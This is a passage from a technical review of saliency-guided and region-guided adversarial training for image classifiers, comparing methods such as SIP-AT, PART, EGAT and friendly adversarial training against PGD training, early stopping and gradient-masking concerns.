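SIP-AT and friendly adversarial training are within a point of each other at every budget on ResNet-18. On WideResNet-34, SIP-AT is 0.9 points higher in clean accuracy, but friendly training is more robust at all four budgets. Friendly training uses no saliency map, so on this dataset a developer can get roughly the same trade-off by stopping the attack early.

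### Human masks and computed maps for birds

CUB-200-2011 contains photographs of 200 bird species, with segmentation masks drawn by people. It has only 5,994 training images, so Redgrave and Czajka started from networks already trained on ImageNet. They trained one set of SIP-AT networks with the hand-drawn masks and another with maps computed from a PGD-trained DenseNet-121.

| Network | Training method | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
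|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | PGD | 34.63 | 27.79 | 22.19 | 13.37 | 4.59 |
| ResNet-50 | TRADES | 51.06 | 39.71 | 27.87 | 10.32 | 1.14 |
| ResNet-50 | Friendly | 53.19 | 43.95 | 35.26 | 20.89 | 5.60 |
| ResNet-50 | PART | 46.68 | 38.00 | 30.07 | 17.54 | 4.19 |
| ResNet-50 | SIP-AT, human masks | 52.28 | 42.65 | 33.74 | 19.55 | 5.04 |
| ResNet-50 | SIP-AT, computed maps | 57.21 | 43.97 | 31.68 | 13.67 | 1.64 |
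| DenseNet-121 | PGD | 37.44 | 30.76 | 24.99 | 15.97 | 5.68 |
| DenseNet-121 | TRADES | 53.34 | 41.30 | 30.18 | 16.98 | 4.16 |
| DenseNet-121 | Friendly | 60.66 | 51.35 | 42.46 | 26.65 | 7.83 |
| DenseNet-121 | PART | 50.78 | 41.86 | 33.56 | 19.70 | 4.85 |
| DenseNet-121 | SIP-AT, human masks | 58.29 | 49.19 | 39.99 | 24.56 | 6.70 |
| DenseNet-121 | SIP-AT, computed maps | 63.32 | 50.11 | 36.69 | 16.69 | 1.69 |

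Computed maps give about 5 points more clean accuracy than human masks, but networks trained with human masks are much more robust at 4/255 and 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka point out that the computed maps often include things outside the bird that help to predict the species, such as a hummingbird feeder.

The strength of the attack could also explain the difference. A computed map spares the values with the largest gradients anywhere in the image, while a human mask spares the whole bird, including parts with small gradients, and leaves influential background pixels open to attack. The computed maps may therefore weaken the attack more, which would account for their higher clean accuracy and lower robustness.

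More surprisingly, the human-mask networks withstood attacks on the whole image better than PGD-trained ones at every budget, even though the attack used in training never changed a pixel inside the bird's outline. Their lead is 15 to 18 points at 1/255 and shrinks to about a point or less at 8/255. A convolutional network applies the same filters to every part of an image, so filters that learn to resist changes in the background may also resist them on the bird. The PGD baseline also isn't hard to beat here, because its clean accuracy is less than half that of an ordinary network.

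Friendly adversarial training stops the attack early and uses no human masks. In this experiment, it outperforms SIP-AT with human masks on clean images and at all four budgets, on both networks. The lead is small on ResNet-50 and reaches 2.5 points on DenseNet-121.

### Why opposite rules can both raise clean accuracy

PART and SIP-AT lower the perturbation budget in different places, but neither raises it anywhere. Every perturbation they allow is also available to ordinary PGD training, so the highest loss the attack can reach stays the same or falls. The network therefore has an easier task and loses less clean accuracy.

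Experiments that change the budget on all pixels at once show how large this effect can be. In *SORA* (2026), a single-step training method called N-FGSM reached 79.05% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and 87.40% with 4/255, or about 2 points for each 1/255. Two other studies raised the training budget above 8/255 and report robust accuracy as well:

- In *Make Some Noise* (2022), raising the budget of GradAlign, another single-step method, from 8/255 to 12/255 lowered clean accuracy from 81.9% to 73.3%. Accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack at 8/255 rose from 48.1% to 50.6%.
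- In *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025), raising the budget of a method called ReBAT to 10/255 partway through training lowered clean accuracy from 82.09% to 77.57%. Accuracy under AutoAttack barely moved, from 50.72% to 50.91%.

Near 8/255, a change in the training budget therefore affects clean accuracy much more than robust accuracy. If PART lowers the budget by 1/255 on half of each image, the average budget is 7.5/255. If these trends continue below 8/255, using 7.5/255 on every pixel would raise clean accuracy by about 1 point and lower robust accuracy by at most 0.3 points. With PGD training on CIFAR-10, PART raised clean accuracy by 0.8 points and AutoAttack accuracy by 0.1. With less frequent mask updates, clean accuracy rose by 1.2 points and AutoAttack accuracy fell by 0.2. The estimate is rough because it comes from other training methods, but it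 suggests that the smaller budget could account for most of these changes, with little due to the saliency map. PART's gain of 0.9 points under AutoAttack with TRADES is harder to attribute to a smaller budget.

Training with a smaller perturbation budget can raise robust accuracy. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) trained networks with budgets from 1/255 to 12/255 and tested them at 8/255. The network trained with 4/255 was the most robust. The study predates AutoAttack, so gradient masking may have affected the ranking.

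The average budget isn't the only thing that matters, however. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) gives each image its own budget, which stays small for images close to the border between two classes. The average budget on CIFAR-10 grew to about 11/255, but the method still improved the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Distributing the budget well can therefore help, at least when a developer divides it among images rather than pixels.

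### Which control would isolate saliency?

The simplest control would change PART or SIP-AT only by moving each mask to random pixels. The number of restricted pixels and the total budget would stay the same, but the mask would no longer indicate which pixels matter.

A random mask changes the attack's strength. In the four-pixel example, an attack that spares two random pixels lowers the cat score by 40/255 on average, compared with 24/255 for an attack with SIP-AT's mask. A network trained with random masks might therefore be more robust because it faced a stronger attack. A second control avoids this problem. The developer would train several networks with uniform budgets between 2/255 and 8/255, pick the one whose clean accuracy matches SIP-AT's, and compare it with the SIP-AT network under AutoAttack at 8/255. If the SIP-AT network is more robust, saliency provides more robustness than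 a smaller uniform budget can at the same clean accuracy.

Neither Zhang, Liu and colleagues nor Redgrave and Czajka ran these controls. The quadrant experiment comes closest, since it moves a fixed total budget around the image, but it doesn't involve saliency.

Shirian and Vadaei (2026), in *Don't Waste the Noise*, compared real and random maps, though for attacking robust networks rather than training them. Their attacker may change colour values by an average of 4/255 across the image, and any single value by up to roughly 12/255. It must therefore choose where to make the larger changes, which isn't necessary under the usual per-pixel limit. The attack is rewarded for shifting its changes towards pixels with above-average gradients. The table shows how often it succeeded, as a percentage of the images that the network had classified correctly.

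| Map that guides the attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2 | 23.9 | 24.0 |
| Random | 14.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 |
| Inverted | 14.5 | 25.9 | 23.4 |
| Real, blurred | 17.6 | 34.4 | 36.2 |
| Real | 19.6 | 37.9 | 36.8 |

The real map beats the random one by 5 to 10 points, so gradients show where a limited budget does the most damage. A blurred map keeps most of this advantage. But a random map also beats no map by 4 to 5 points. Without the random map as a control, the whole improvement of 9 to 14 points would have looked like a benefit of saliency.

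These results suggest that, for the same total budget, an attack that concentrates on important pixels is stronger than one that avoids them. They don't show which attack produces a better network when used for training.

### Can people see the perturbations?

SIP-AT does best at low budgets, which Redgrave and Czajka argue matter most. To support this, they asked 330 people to judge whether photographs of birds had been perturbed. Each participant first saw examples of clean and perturbed images, then judged 50 images: the originals of ten photographs and copies of each attacked at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

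Participants almost always missed the smallest perturbations. They recognised most of those at 4/255 and above, and more than 80% of those at 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that an attack at 8/255 may be too noticeable to count as a real success, and that weaker attacks are more dangerous, especially where a human operator checks the images.

The participants had an easier task than such an operator would, because they knew that some images were perturbed, had seen what to look for, and saw the same photograph at several perturbation strengths. Someone who isn't expecting an attack would probably notice less. Many systems also classify images without anyone looking at them, and a visible perturbation does as much harm there as an invisible one. The photographs were 224 by 224 pixels, so the detection rates may not apply to the tiny images of CIFAR-10.

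SIP-AT has no clear advantage on these bird images, even when the perturbations are small enough that people tend to miss them. At a budget of 1/255, SIP-AT with computed maps is level with friendly adversarial training on ResNet-50 and trails it by 1.2 points on DenseNet-121. At 2/255, it trails by 3.6 points on ResNet-50 and 5.8 on DenseNet-121.

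## Does making a model look at the object make it robust?

PART (Zhang, Liu and colleagues) and SIP-AT use a saliency map to limit the attack during training. Other methods instead discourage the model from relying on pixels that an annotation or the model's own gradients mark as unimportant. But a network that relies only on the object may still be easy to fool. If it ignores the sofa behind a cat, an attacker gains nothing by changing the sofa but can still change the cat.

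### Penalising gradients outside the box

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) presents a method that aims to correct models that reach the right answer from the wrong evidence, such as a network that recognises a boat by the water around it. An annotator marks the parts of an input that should not affect the answer, and an extra loss term penalises the model's gradient there.

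KC and Zhang (2021), in *Improving the trustworthiness of image classification models by utilizing bounding-box annotations*, added a second penalty for the pixels inside the box:

$$\mathcal{L} + \lambda_1\sum_{j\in M}\Big(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_j}\Big)^2 + \lambda_2\sum_{j\notin M}\Big(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_j}\Big)^2$$

Here $M$ is the set of pixels inside the box. Setting $\lambda_1 = 0$ gives the penalty of Ross and colleagues. Setting $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2$ gives the ordinary penalty on gradient size, which needs no box.

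KC and Zhang want the loss to be sensitive to the object and insensitive to everything else. However, their formula can only penalize a large gradient less inside the box than outside it, never reward it. With $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = 10$, a gradient of 2 incurs a penalty of 4 inside the box and 40 outside it.

The experiment used a ResNet-50 trained on half of the 11,788 bird photographs in CUB-200-2011, with the rest split evenly between choosing the checkpoint, choosing the penalties and testing. It compared four kinds of training: unequal penalties, equal penalties, ordinary training, and ordinary training on images with everything outside the bounding box set to zero. The attack was the one-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM), with budgets from 0 to 0.2 (51/255) on a scale from 0 to 1. Unequal penalties gave higher clean accuracy than ordinary training and more robustness than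 equal penalties, especially at large budgets.

This is weak evidence that the boxes made the network robust. KC and Zhang chose the penalties separately for each budget, so their curve of robust accuracy doesn't describe any single network. They also had 196 combinations of penalties to choose from for the unequal version, including all 14 available for the equal version. The unequal version therefore could never do worse than the equal one on the images used for choosing, even if the boxes were useless. A one-step attack is also a much easier test than PGD.

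The penalties did seem to move the saliency maps towards the birds. KC and Zhang drew a box around the bright part of each map and measured the share of test images that the network classified correctly and for which this box overlapped the true box well enough. The share was 34% with unequal penalties, 30% with equal penalties and 24% with ordinary training. The figure for equal penalties varied so much between runs that the two kinds of penalty are hard to rank.

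Blacking out the background during training also gave 30%, and the resulting map was still scattered in the example KC and Zhang show. Training without backgrounds doesn't teach a network to ignore them. In a linear model, each training step changes a weight in proportion to its pixel's value, so the weight of a pixel that is always zero keeps its initial value.

### Masking pixels with low gradients

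Most image datasets have no boxes. Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, let the network choose the unimportant pixels itself. At each training step, their method does the following:

1. It computes the gradient of the network's output with respect to every pixel.
2. It makes a copy of the image, $\tilde{x}$, in which random values replace a fixed share $k$ of the pixels, starting with those that have the lowest gradients.
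3. It trains the network to classify the original image correctly and to give the same output for the copy.

The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}\big(\Phi(x),y\big) + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(\tilde{x})\big),$$

where $p$ is the list of class probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two such lists are. If the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.8 for the original and 0.6 for the copy, and "dog" gets the rest, the divergence is about 0.09. It is zero when the two outputs are identical.

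Ismail and colleagues wanted clearer saliency maps. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of bird photographs, most gradients moved close to zero while a few stood out. When they removed the highest-ranked pixels from MNIST digits, accuracy fell faster than it did for an ordinary network. They take this as a sign of better maps, but it could also mean that the network depends on fewer pixels.

There is only modest reason to expect this method to make a model robust. It trains the network to ignore pixels that already had little influence, but an attacker gains most from changing the other pixels. If gradient values followed a normal distribution, the half with the smallest magnitudes would account for only a fifth of the total magnitude. In a linear model, setting that half to zero would mean an attacker needed a perturbation a quarter larger.

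The phrase "lowest gradients" is also ambiguous. Ismail and colleagues describe gradients near zero as uninformative, but their formula sorts the signed gradients in ascending order, which puts strongly negative ones first. For the score $3a - b + 0.1c$, sorting by magnitude would mask $c$ first, but the formula masks $b$ first, even though $b$ affects the score ten times as much as $c$. A network that learns to ignore $b$ loses some real evidence but becomes harder to attack.

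### Two studies with opposite results

In *Does Saliency-Based Training bring Robustness for Deep Neural Networks in Image Classification?*, Karkehabadi (2023) found that networks with saliency-guided training did worse under attack than ordinary ones, though their clean accuracy was almost the same (98.8% against 99.3% on MNIST and 82.2% against 82.8% on CIFAR-10).

Guesmi, Aswani and Shafique (2024), in *Exploring the Interplay of Interpretability and Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, found that saliency-guided training improved robustness, and presented this as contradicting earlier work by Karkehabadi and others. On MNIST, an ordinary network kept 27.9% accuracy under FGSM at a budget of 0.25. Saliency-guided training raised this to 51.8% with 30% of the pixels masked and to 44.3% with 50% masked. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy by more than 20 points under FGSM at a budget of 0.025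 (about 6/255).

The two studies used the same datasets but differed in nearly everything else:

| | Karkehabadi | Guesmi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST network | Two convolutional layers | AlexNet |
| CIFAR-10 network | ResNet-18, pre-trained on ImageNet | ResNet-18 |
| Share masked, MNIST | 50% | 30% or 50% |
| Share masked, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 10% or 20% |
| Optimiser | Adadelta | Stochastic gradient descent |
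| Attacks | FGSM, PGD, PGD without a random start | FGSM, PGD, iterated FGSM with momentum |
| Budgets | Shown only in graphs | 0.05 to 0.4 on MNIST; 0.02 and 0.025 quoted for CIFAR-10 |
| Robustness compared with ordinary training | Lower | Higher |

Heavier masking may explain part of the disagreement on CIFAR-10, because Karkehabadi masked at least two and a half times as many pixels as Guesmi and colleagues did. It can't explain the disagreement on MNIST, where Guesmi and colleagues found that networks trained with 50% masking still beat ordinary ones. The methods may also have masked pixels in different orders. Karkehabadi describes sorting gradients by magnitude, while the formulas of Guesmi and colleagues and of Ismail and colleagues sort them in ascending order.

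Karkehabadi argues that robustness is lower because attacks follow the gradient, so a network whose gradients are concentrated on the object gives them a clear target. But when an attack can change each pixel by only a limited amount, a concentrated gradient is harder to exploit than an evenly spread one of the same Euclidean length.

The gains on MNIST may come mostly from training on noisy images rather than from saliency. Most pixels in a digit image are black background. Saliency-guided training fills some of them with random values that can be as bright as the digit, and the network learns to classify the digit correctly anyway. An attack that brightens the background by 0.2 is then a smaller change than many the network saw in training. Filling the same number of randomly chosen pixels with random values would show how much of the gain comes from the noise alone, but neither study included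 that control.

Both studies also used only gradient attacks, and Guesmi and colleagues don't state how many steps their PGD attack took. A method that drives most gradients towards zero needs to be tested with a gradient-free attack or AutoAttack to check for gradient masking. Guesmi and colleagues' result is better documented, because they give more detail and average five tests, but it doesn't settle whether saliency-guided training makes networks robust.

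### Masking before or after the attack

Two methods add adversarial examples to saliency-guided training. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2022), in *Saliency Guided Adversarial Training for Learning Generalizable Features*, mask the image first and then attack the masked copy. Their method, SGA, uses the loss

$$\mathcal{L}\big(\Phi(x),y\big) + \lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(\tilde{x}+\delta^*)\big).$$

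The perturbation $\delta^*$ comes from FGSM with a budget drawn at random between 0.01 and 0.05. Li, Qiang and colleagues keep the signs of the gradients when choosing which pixels to mask in SGA, arguing that strongly negative gradients often mark other objects in the background.

SGA is meant to help classifiers of chest X-rays work in new hospitals. Such a classifier may learn to recognise a tag at the border of the scan, which predicts the diagnosis in one hospital but not in another. Li, Qiang and colleagues hoped that adversarial training would remove such shortcuts and that masking would remove irrelevant features. They consider attacks rare in medical imaging and didn't measure robust accuracy.

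They trained a ResNet-18 to detect COVID-19 using scans from a set of 6,334, then tested it on held-out scans from that set and on an external collection. The table gives the AUROC, the chance that the network scores a random positive scan higher than a random negative one.

| Training method | Same source | External source |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| FGSM training, no masking | 0.76 | 0.81 |
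| SGA, 5% masked | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| SGA, 10% masked | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| SGA, 15% masked | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| SGA, 20% masked | 0.81 | 0.80 |

All the versions trained with attacks do better than ordinary training on the external scans. Masking improves the scores on scans from the same source, but it has no clear benefit on the external scans, where it was supposed to matter most. There it helps at 10% and hurts at the other three settings. The negative scans in the external test came from healthy people in a single American hospital, while the positive scans came from figures and websites around the world, which may make the two groups easier to separate.

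Guesmi and colleagues reverse the order in adversarial saliency-guided training (ASGT). They first attack the image, which gives $x'$, and then mask the pixels of $x'$ with the lowest gradients, which gives $\tilde{x}'$:

$$\mathcal{L}\big(\Phi(x),y\big) + \mathcal{L}\big(\Phi(x'),y\big) + \lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\tilde{x}')\,\|\,p(x)\big)$$

They reason that the features that still let the network classify an attacked image correctly are worth keeping, but the masking step doesn't check whether the network classified the image correctly. If the attack succeeded, the pixels with the highest gradients may be the ones that misled the network.

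They compared five training methods on MNIST under PGD with a budget of 0.2:

| Training method | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.36% |
| FGSM training | 8.33% |
| Saliency-guided training | 49.08% |
| SGA | 48.95% |
| ASGT | 55.69% |

The FGSM-trained network is less robust than the ordinary one, so ASGT's lead over it is weak evidence of robustness. One-step training can produce networks that resist only one-step attacks, and the comparison leaves out PGD training, the standard defence. The abstract reports a 35% improvement at this budget, which matches neither ASGT's 39-point lead over ordinary training nor its 47-point lead over FGSM training.

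SGA does no better here than saliency-guided training without any attack. ASGT leads SGA by almost 7 points, but this may be due to an extra term in its loss, $\mathcal{L}(\Phi(x'),y)$, rather than the order of masking and attacking. The extra term is plain adversarial training on the unmasked attack, and adding it to SGA would make the comparison fair.

### EGAT and its greyscale masks

Chen and colleagues combine PGD training with a reference mask in explanation-guided adversarial training (EGAT). Their loss has four terms:

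$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{egl}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$$

- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}$ is the ordinary classification loss on the clean image.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ penalises differences between the clean image and a PGD-attacked copy, both in the network's output and, with a weight of 0.2, in its Grad-CAM heatmap.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{egl}}$ penalises differences between the heatmap and the reference mask.
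- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$ uses blends of two training images from the same class. The network has to classify the blend correctly, and its heatmap has to match a blend of the two heatmaps. A further part keeps the heatmaps small.

The reference mask is a greyscale copy of the image. Chen and colleagues chose it to avoid the cost of annotation and argue that it captures contrast and object boundaries. But a greyscale image records brightness, which depends on the scene. The mask highlights a white dog on dark grass, but if the dog is black and standing on snow, it highlights the snow. The term therefore trains the network to look at bright areas, whether or not they contain the object.

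Chen and colleagues tested EGAT with a ResNet-50 on two benchmarks. VLCS has about 25,000 photographs in five classes, drawn from four older datasets. Terra Incognita has about 11,000 photographs of animals in ten classes, taken by automatic cameras at four locations. Chen and colleagues trained and tested a separate network on each of the four datasets and each of the four locations. The main attack was PGD-10 with a budget of 0.02, or about 5/255.

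The abstract reports a 37% gain in adversarial accuracy without naming the baseline. The figure matches the results on VLCS, where EGAT averages 62.8% and the two best alternatives, IGR and DRE, each average 25.9%. IGR penalises large gradients, and DRE keeps saliency maps consistent across data sources. The gain is thus about 37 percentage points over methods that don't train on PGD attacks. On Terra Incognita, EGAT averages 50.1%, 28 points above the best alternative. The baselines don't include standard PGD training.

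Chen and colleagues' tests with parts of the method removed are more informative. The table gives averages over the four locations in Terra Incognita. The last column shows how many percentage points the probability of the correct class falls when the region highlighted by the heatmap is removed.

| Version | Clean | PGD-10 | Fall without highlighted region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.4 | 10.5 | 52.3 |
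| EGAT without the attack term | 86.1 | 21.5 | 59.0 |
| EGAT without the reference mask | 83.6 | 52.3 | 55.3 |
| Full EGAT | 84.2 | 50.1 | 66.2 |

Without the reference mask, EGAT is slightly more robust. Its accuracy under attack is equal or higher in six of the eight parts of the two benchmarks, and its average on VLCS is 64.0%, versus 62.8% for the full method. Removing the attack term lowers accuracy under attack by 29 points on Terra Incognita. Nearly all of EGAT's robustness therefore comes from training on PGD attacks, perhaps with some help from the remaining terms. The version without the mask still keeps heatmaps stable under attack, so the experiment doesn't show whether keeping them stable helps.

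The mask does improve the heatmaps, which depend more closely on what the network uses. Chen and colleagues note that a developer who doesn't need explanations may reasonably leave out the mask term.

They also tried hand-made masks in place of the greyscale ones, but report only clean accuracy on data from other sources. It rose from 39.0% to 45.4% on SUN09 and from 46.6% to 56.8% on VOC2007, both part of VLCS. Marking the object helps a network classify unfamiliar photographs, but this test does not show whether it also helps against attacks.

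### Refinement guided by LIME

In *Explainability-Guided Defense*, Wang, Nayyem and colleagues (2026) use LIME to choose which pixels to suppress. LIME hides parts of an image, records how the model's output changes and fits a simple linear model to the results. They flag a pixel as spurious if LIME gives it a high score that a separate ResNet-50 doesn't support, if its gradient is large, or if its score varies a lot between slightly different copies of the image. They then mask the flagged pixels, penalise gradients there, add FGSM training and repeat the process.

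On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.01 rose from 44.1% to 71.4%, and on CIFAR-100 from 23.1% to 42.0%. This budget is less than 3/255, and the baseline is the network before refinement, which had no adversarial training. FGSM training alone might produce a similar gain, so we can't tell from these figures what LIME contributes.

Under FGSM at a budget of 0.01, the refined network averages 87.2% on photographs corrupted with blur, noise or weather effects, but scores 72.6% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. This is odd, because corruption normally makes images harder to classify. The two figures may come from networks trained differently, but Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference.

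They also derive a lower limit on the budget an attacker needs. The derivation treats the gradients at the flagged pixels as zero, but the training only makes them small. Many small gradients can add up, so an attacker may need a smaller budget than this limit.

### Learning the parts of the object

Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness*, use masks to teach a network which parts make up an object. Their model first divides the object into parts, such as a head, a body and legs. A tiny classifier then identifies the object from this division. They train the two together.

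A gradient penalty shows the network only whether each pixel belongs to the object, while a part mask also labels which part the pixel shows. Because the classifier works from the parts, an attacker has to change the part map so that it suggests another class, for instance by changing a region's label from "beak" to "snout". This may take a more coordinated change than raising a single class score, though the attacker can still target the part labels directly.

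The part-based models had higher clean and robust accuracy than a ResNet-50 on all three datasets that Sitawarin and colleagues tested. At the same level of robustness, their clean accuracy was up to 15 percentage points higher. They also relied less on texture and were more robust to common image corruptions and to misleading correlations in the training data. These are the most encouraging robustness results for hand-made masks, because both kinds of accuracy improved.

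Part-based models have two drawbacks that a box-based penalty avoids. Someone has to outline every part in the training images, and the part model is still used after training. *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (2026) raises both, noting that researchers had tested such models only on small datasets with suitable part labels, and that the models add many parameters. Some of the gain over a ResNet-50 could come from the larger network. The paper also warns that ROCK, another part-based model, contains a step that gradients cannot pass through, which may make ROCK look more robust than it is.

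### Attacks inside the object

A simple calculation shows how much protection a network can get from ignoring the background. In a linear model, the budget an attacker needs is

$$\epsilon = \frac{\text{lead of the true class}}{G_{\text{in}} + G_{\text{out}}},$$

where $G_{\text{in}}$ and $G_{\text{out}}$ are the sums of the absolute gradients of that lead inside and outside the object. Suppose the lead is 1, $G_{\text{in}}$ is 6 and $G_{\text{out}}$ is 4. The attacker needs a budget of 0.1. If training removes all sensitivity to the background and changes nothing else, the attacker needs 1/6, or about 0.167. If the network makes up for the lost evidence by relying more on the object, and $G_{\text{in}}$ rises to 10, the budget is back at 0.1.

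Training can't also drive $G_{\text{in}}$ to zero, because the network would then have nothing left to base its classification on. Ross and colleagues' penalty doesn't limit $G_{\text{in}}$. KC and Zhang's extension does, but only through an ordinary gradient penalty, which doesn't need boxes.

The protection is also small compared with what defences need. An attack with a budget of 1/255 reduced the ordinary CIFAR-10 network of Mangla and colleagues to 48% accuracy. For an attack with a budget of 8/255 to do no more damage than that, the network's total sensitivity would have to fall to an eighth of its original value. If ignoring the background were the only change, the background would have to account for at least seven eighths of the original sensitivity, which would be unusual in most settings.

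The theory behind EGAT has the same limitation. Chen and colleagues prove that a network's output changes little between two images if it has small gradients in the background and a smooth saliency map. Their proof assumes that the two images have identical object pixels. They apply the result to a clean image and its attacked copy, which violates this assumption because PGD changes the object too.

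Region guidance is better suited to changes that stay outside the object, such as a new camera location, a different hospital's tags on an X-ray, or a sticker that an attacker places on the wall behind a person. Chen and colleagues' tests on unfamiliar data fit this. After training on Caltech101, EGAT classified 38.2% of LabelMe images correctly, compared with 28.1% for ordinary training, and it had the best average rank of six methods over twelve such tests. However, the plain gradient penalty did better than EGAT on SUN09 and VOC2007 when both were trained on Caltech101.

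Researchers could measure the protection by running PGD twice on each test image, once with changes allowed only outside the object mask and once with changes allowed only inside it. A network that has learned to ignore the background should withstand the background attack much better than an ordinary network. Any improvement against the object attack would have to come from something else, such as smaller gradients on the object.

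## How do the gains compare with PGD training and early stopping?

Researchers usually judge a saliency method by how much it improves robust accuracy over PGD training. That gain also depends on how well they trained the PGD network and how strong their test attack was. On CIFAR-10, early stopping (keeping the best checkpoint instead of the last) adds about 8 points to a PGD network's robust accuracy, which is more than most saliency methods add.

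### The best checkpoint and the last one

Rice and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues with a wide ResNet. They trained it for 200 epochs and divided the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Shortly after the first cut, the network reached a robust accuracy of 56.8% under PGD-10 at 8/255. By the end of training, this had fallen to 48.6%. Other datasets show the same pattern (the final figures are averages over the last five epochs):

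| Dataset | Budget | Best checkpoint | End of training | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |

The ImageNet figure is the least certain, because accuracy there swung widely from one epoch to the next.

Early stopping does not help clean accuracy. The best CIFAR-10 checkpoint classified 86.1% of clean images correctly, and the final network 86.6%.

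Many supposed improvements on PGD training were no better than PGD training with early stopping. TRADES had reported a robust accuracy of 56.6% under PGD-20, but the best PGD checkpoint of Rice and colleagues reached 57.7% under the same attack. The TRADES result also came from an early checkpoint, and when Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end of training, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%.

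They also tried other remedies for overfitting on a pre-activation ResNet-18, a close variant of ResNet-18. These included penalties on large weights, blanking out a square of each image, and blending pairs of images. At the end of training, the best of these reached 51.2%, while early stopping gave 53.1%. Only extra training images clearly beat early stopping. With 500,000 extra images, the best checkpoint reached 59.8%.

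The 53.1% came from a checkpoint chosen on 1,000 held-out training images. Choosing it on the test images gave 53.3%, so selecting on test data inflated the result only slightly in this case. The learning rate had a larger effect, with the best checkpoint's robust accuracy ranging from 49.0% to 54.0% across different starting and final rates. A lead of a point or two over PGD training may therefore reflect the training settings rather than the method.

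The cause of robust overfitting is less clear than the remedy. Stutz (2021) called robust overfitting poorly understood in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, and found that networks keep more of their robustness on new images when small changes to their weights barely affect the loss under attack.

### Stopping the attack early

Friendly adversarial training, from Zhang, Xu and colleagues, changes the training attack instead of the choice of checkpoint. It looks for the perturbation with the lowest loss among those that clearly fool the model:

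$$\arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(\Phi(x+\delta),y\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathcal{L}\big(\Phi(x+\delta),y\big) - \min_{j}\mathcal{L}\big(\Phi(x+\delta),j\big) \ge \rho$$

The condition requires some wrong label $j$ to fit better than the correct label $y$ by a margin $\rho$. The algorithm approximates $\rho$ as the step size times $\tau$, the number of extra steps it takes after the predicted label becomes wrong.

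Suppose the true class leads by 0.5 and each PGD step lowers the lead by 0.2. After three steps the lead is −0.1 and the model misclassifies the image. With $\tau = 0$, the model trains on this image. With $\tau = 1$, PGD takes one more step and the model trains on an image with a lead of −0.3. Ordinary PGD-10 would take all ten steps and reach −1.5 if the perturbation budget allowed it.

The argument for stopping early is that robust accuracy counts only whether an attack succeeds, so once one allowed change fools the model, a larger error on the same image doesn't lower the score further. Zhang, Xu and colleagues used this to derive an upper bound on the error under attack that is tighter than the one behind TRADES. The attack also gets stronger automatically during training, because PGD needs more steps to fool a more robust model.

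In their experiments, clean accuracy kept falling as $\tau$ rose, while robust accuracy levelled off at a $\tau$ of about 2. They recommend choosing a value from 0 to 3. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results, in percent, for wide ResNets tested at 8/255:

| Training method | Training budget | Clean | PGD-20 | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8/255 | 87.30 | 45.80 | 46.80 |
| Friendly | 8/255 | 89.34 | 46.13 | 46.82 |
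| Friendly | 16/255 | 87.00 | 49.86 | 48.65 |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 84.92 | 56.61 | 54.47 |
| Friendly TRADES | 8/255 | 86.60 | 55.98 | 54.29 |
| Friendly TRADES | 16/255 | 84.39 | 57.12 | 54.36 |

At the same training budget, friendly training adds 2 points of clean accuracy and leaves robust accuracy almost unchanged. On a ResNet-18, friendly training with $\tau = 3$ also worked at budgets up to about 23/255, while ordinary PGD training failed above roughly 15/255.

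However, the PGD scores in the table come from an earlier paper and are close to what Rice and colleagues measured at the end of training. Their best PGD checkpoint reached 86.1% clean accuracy and 57.7% under PGD-20. Compared with friendly training at the larger budget, that is 8 points higher in robustness and 0.9 points lower in clean accuracy. Friendly TRADES at 8/255 comes close to the same trade-off. The networks differ slightly in depth, but stopping training early seems to improve robustness more than stopping the attack early, which mainly protects clean accuracy.

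### How gradient masking works

PGD finds only the adversarial examples it can reach by following the gradient. A network with masked gradients still has adversarial examples near its inputs, but its gradients vanish or point the wrong way, so the attack fails and the network looks robust.

Croce and Hein (2020) explain in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that gradients can vanish just because a network's scores are large. Suppose the true class leads its only rival by 1, so the rival's probability is 0.27. Multiplying both scores by 200 doesn't change any predictions, so every adversarial example still works. But the rival's probability drops to about $10^{-87}$, which rounds to zero in single precision. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then exactly zero. PGD uses the sign of the gradient to choose each step, so it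 doesn't move.

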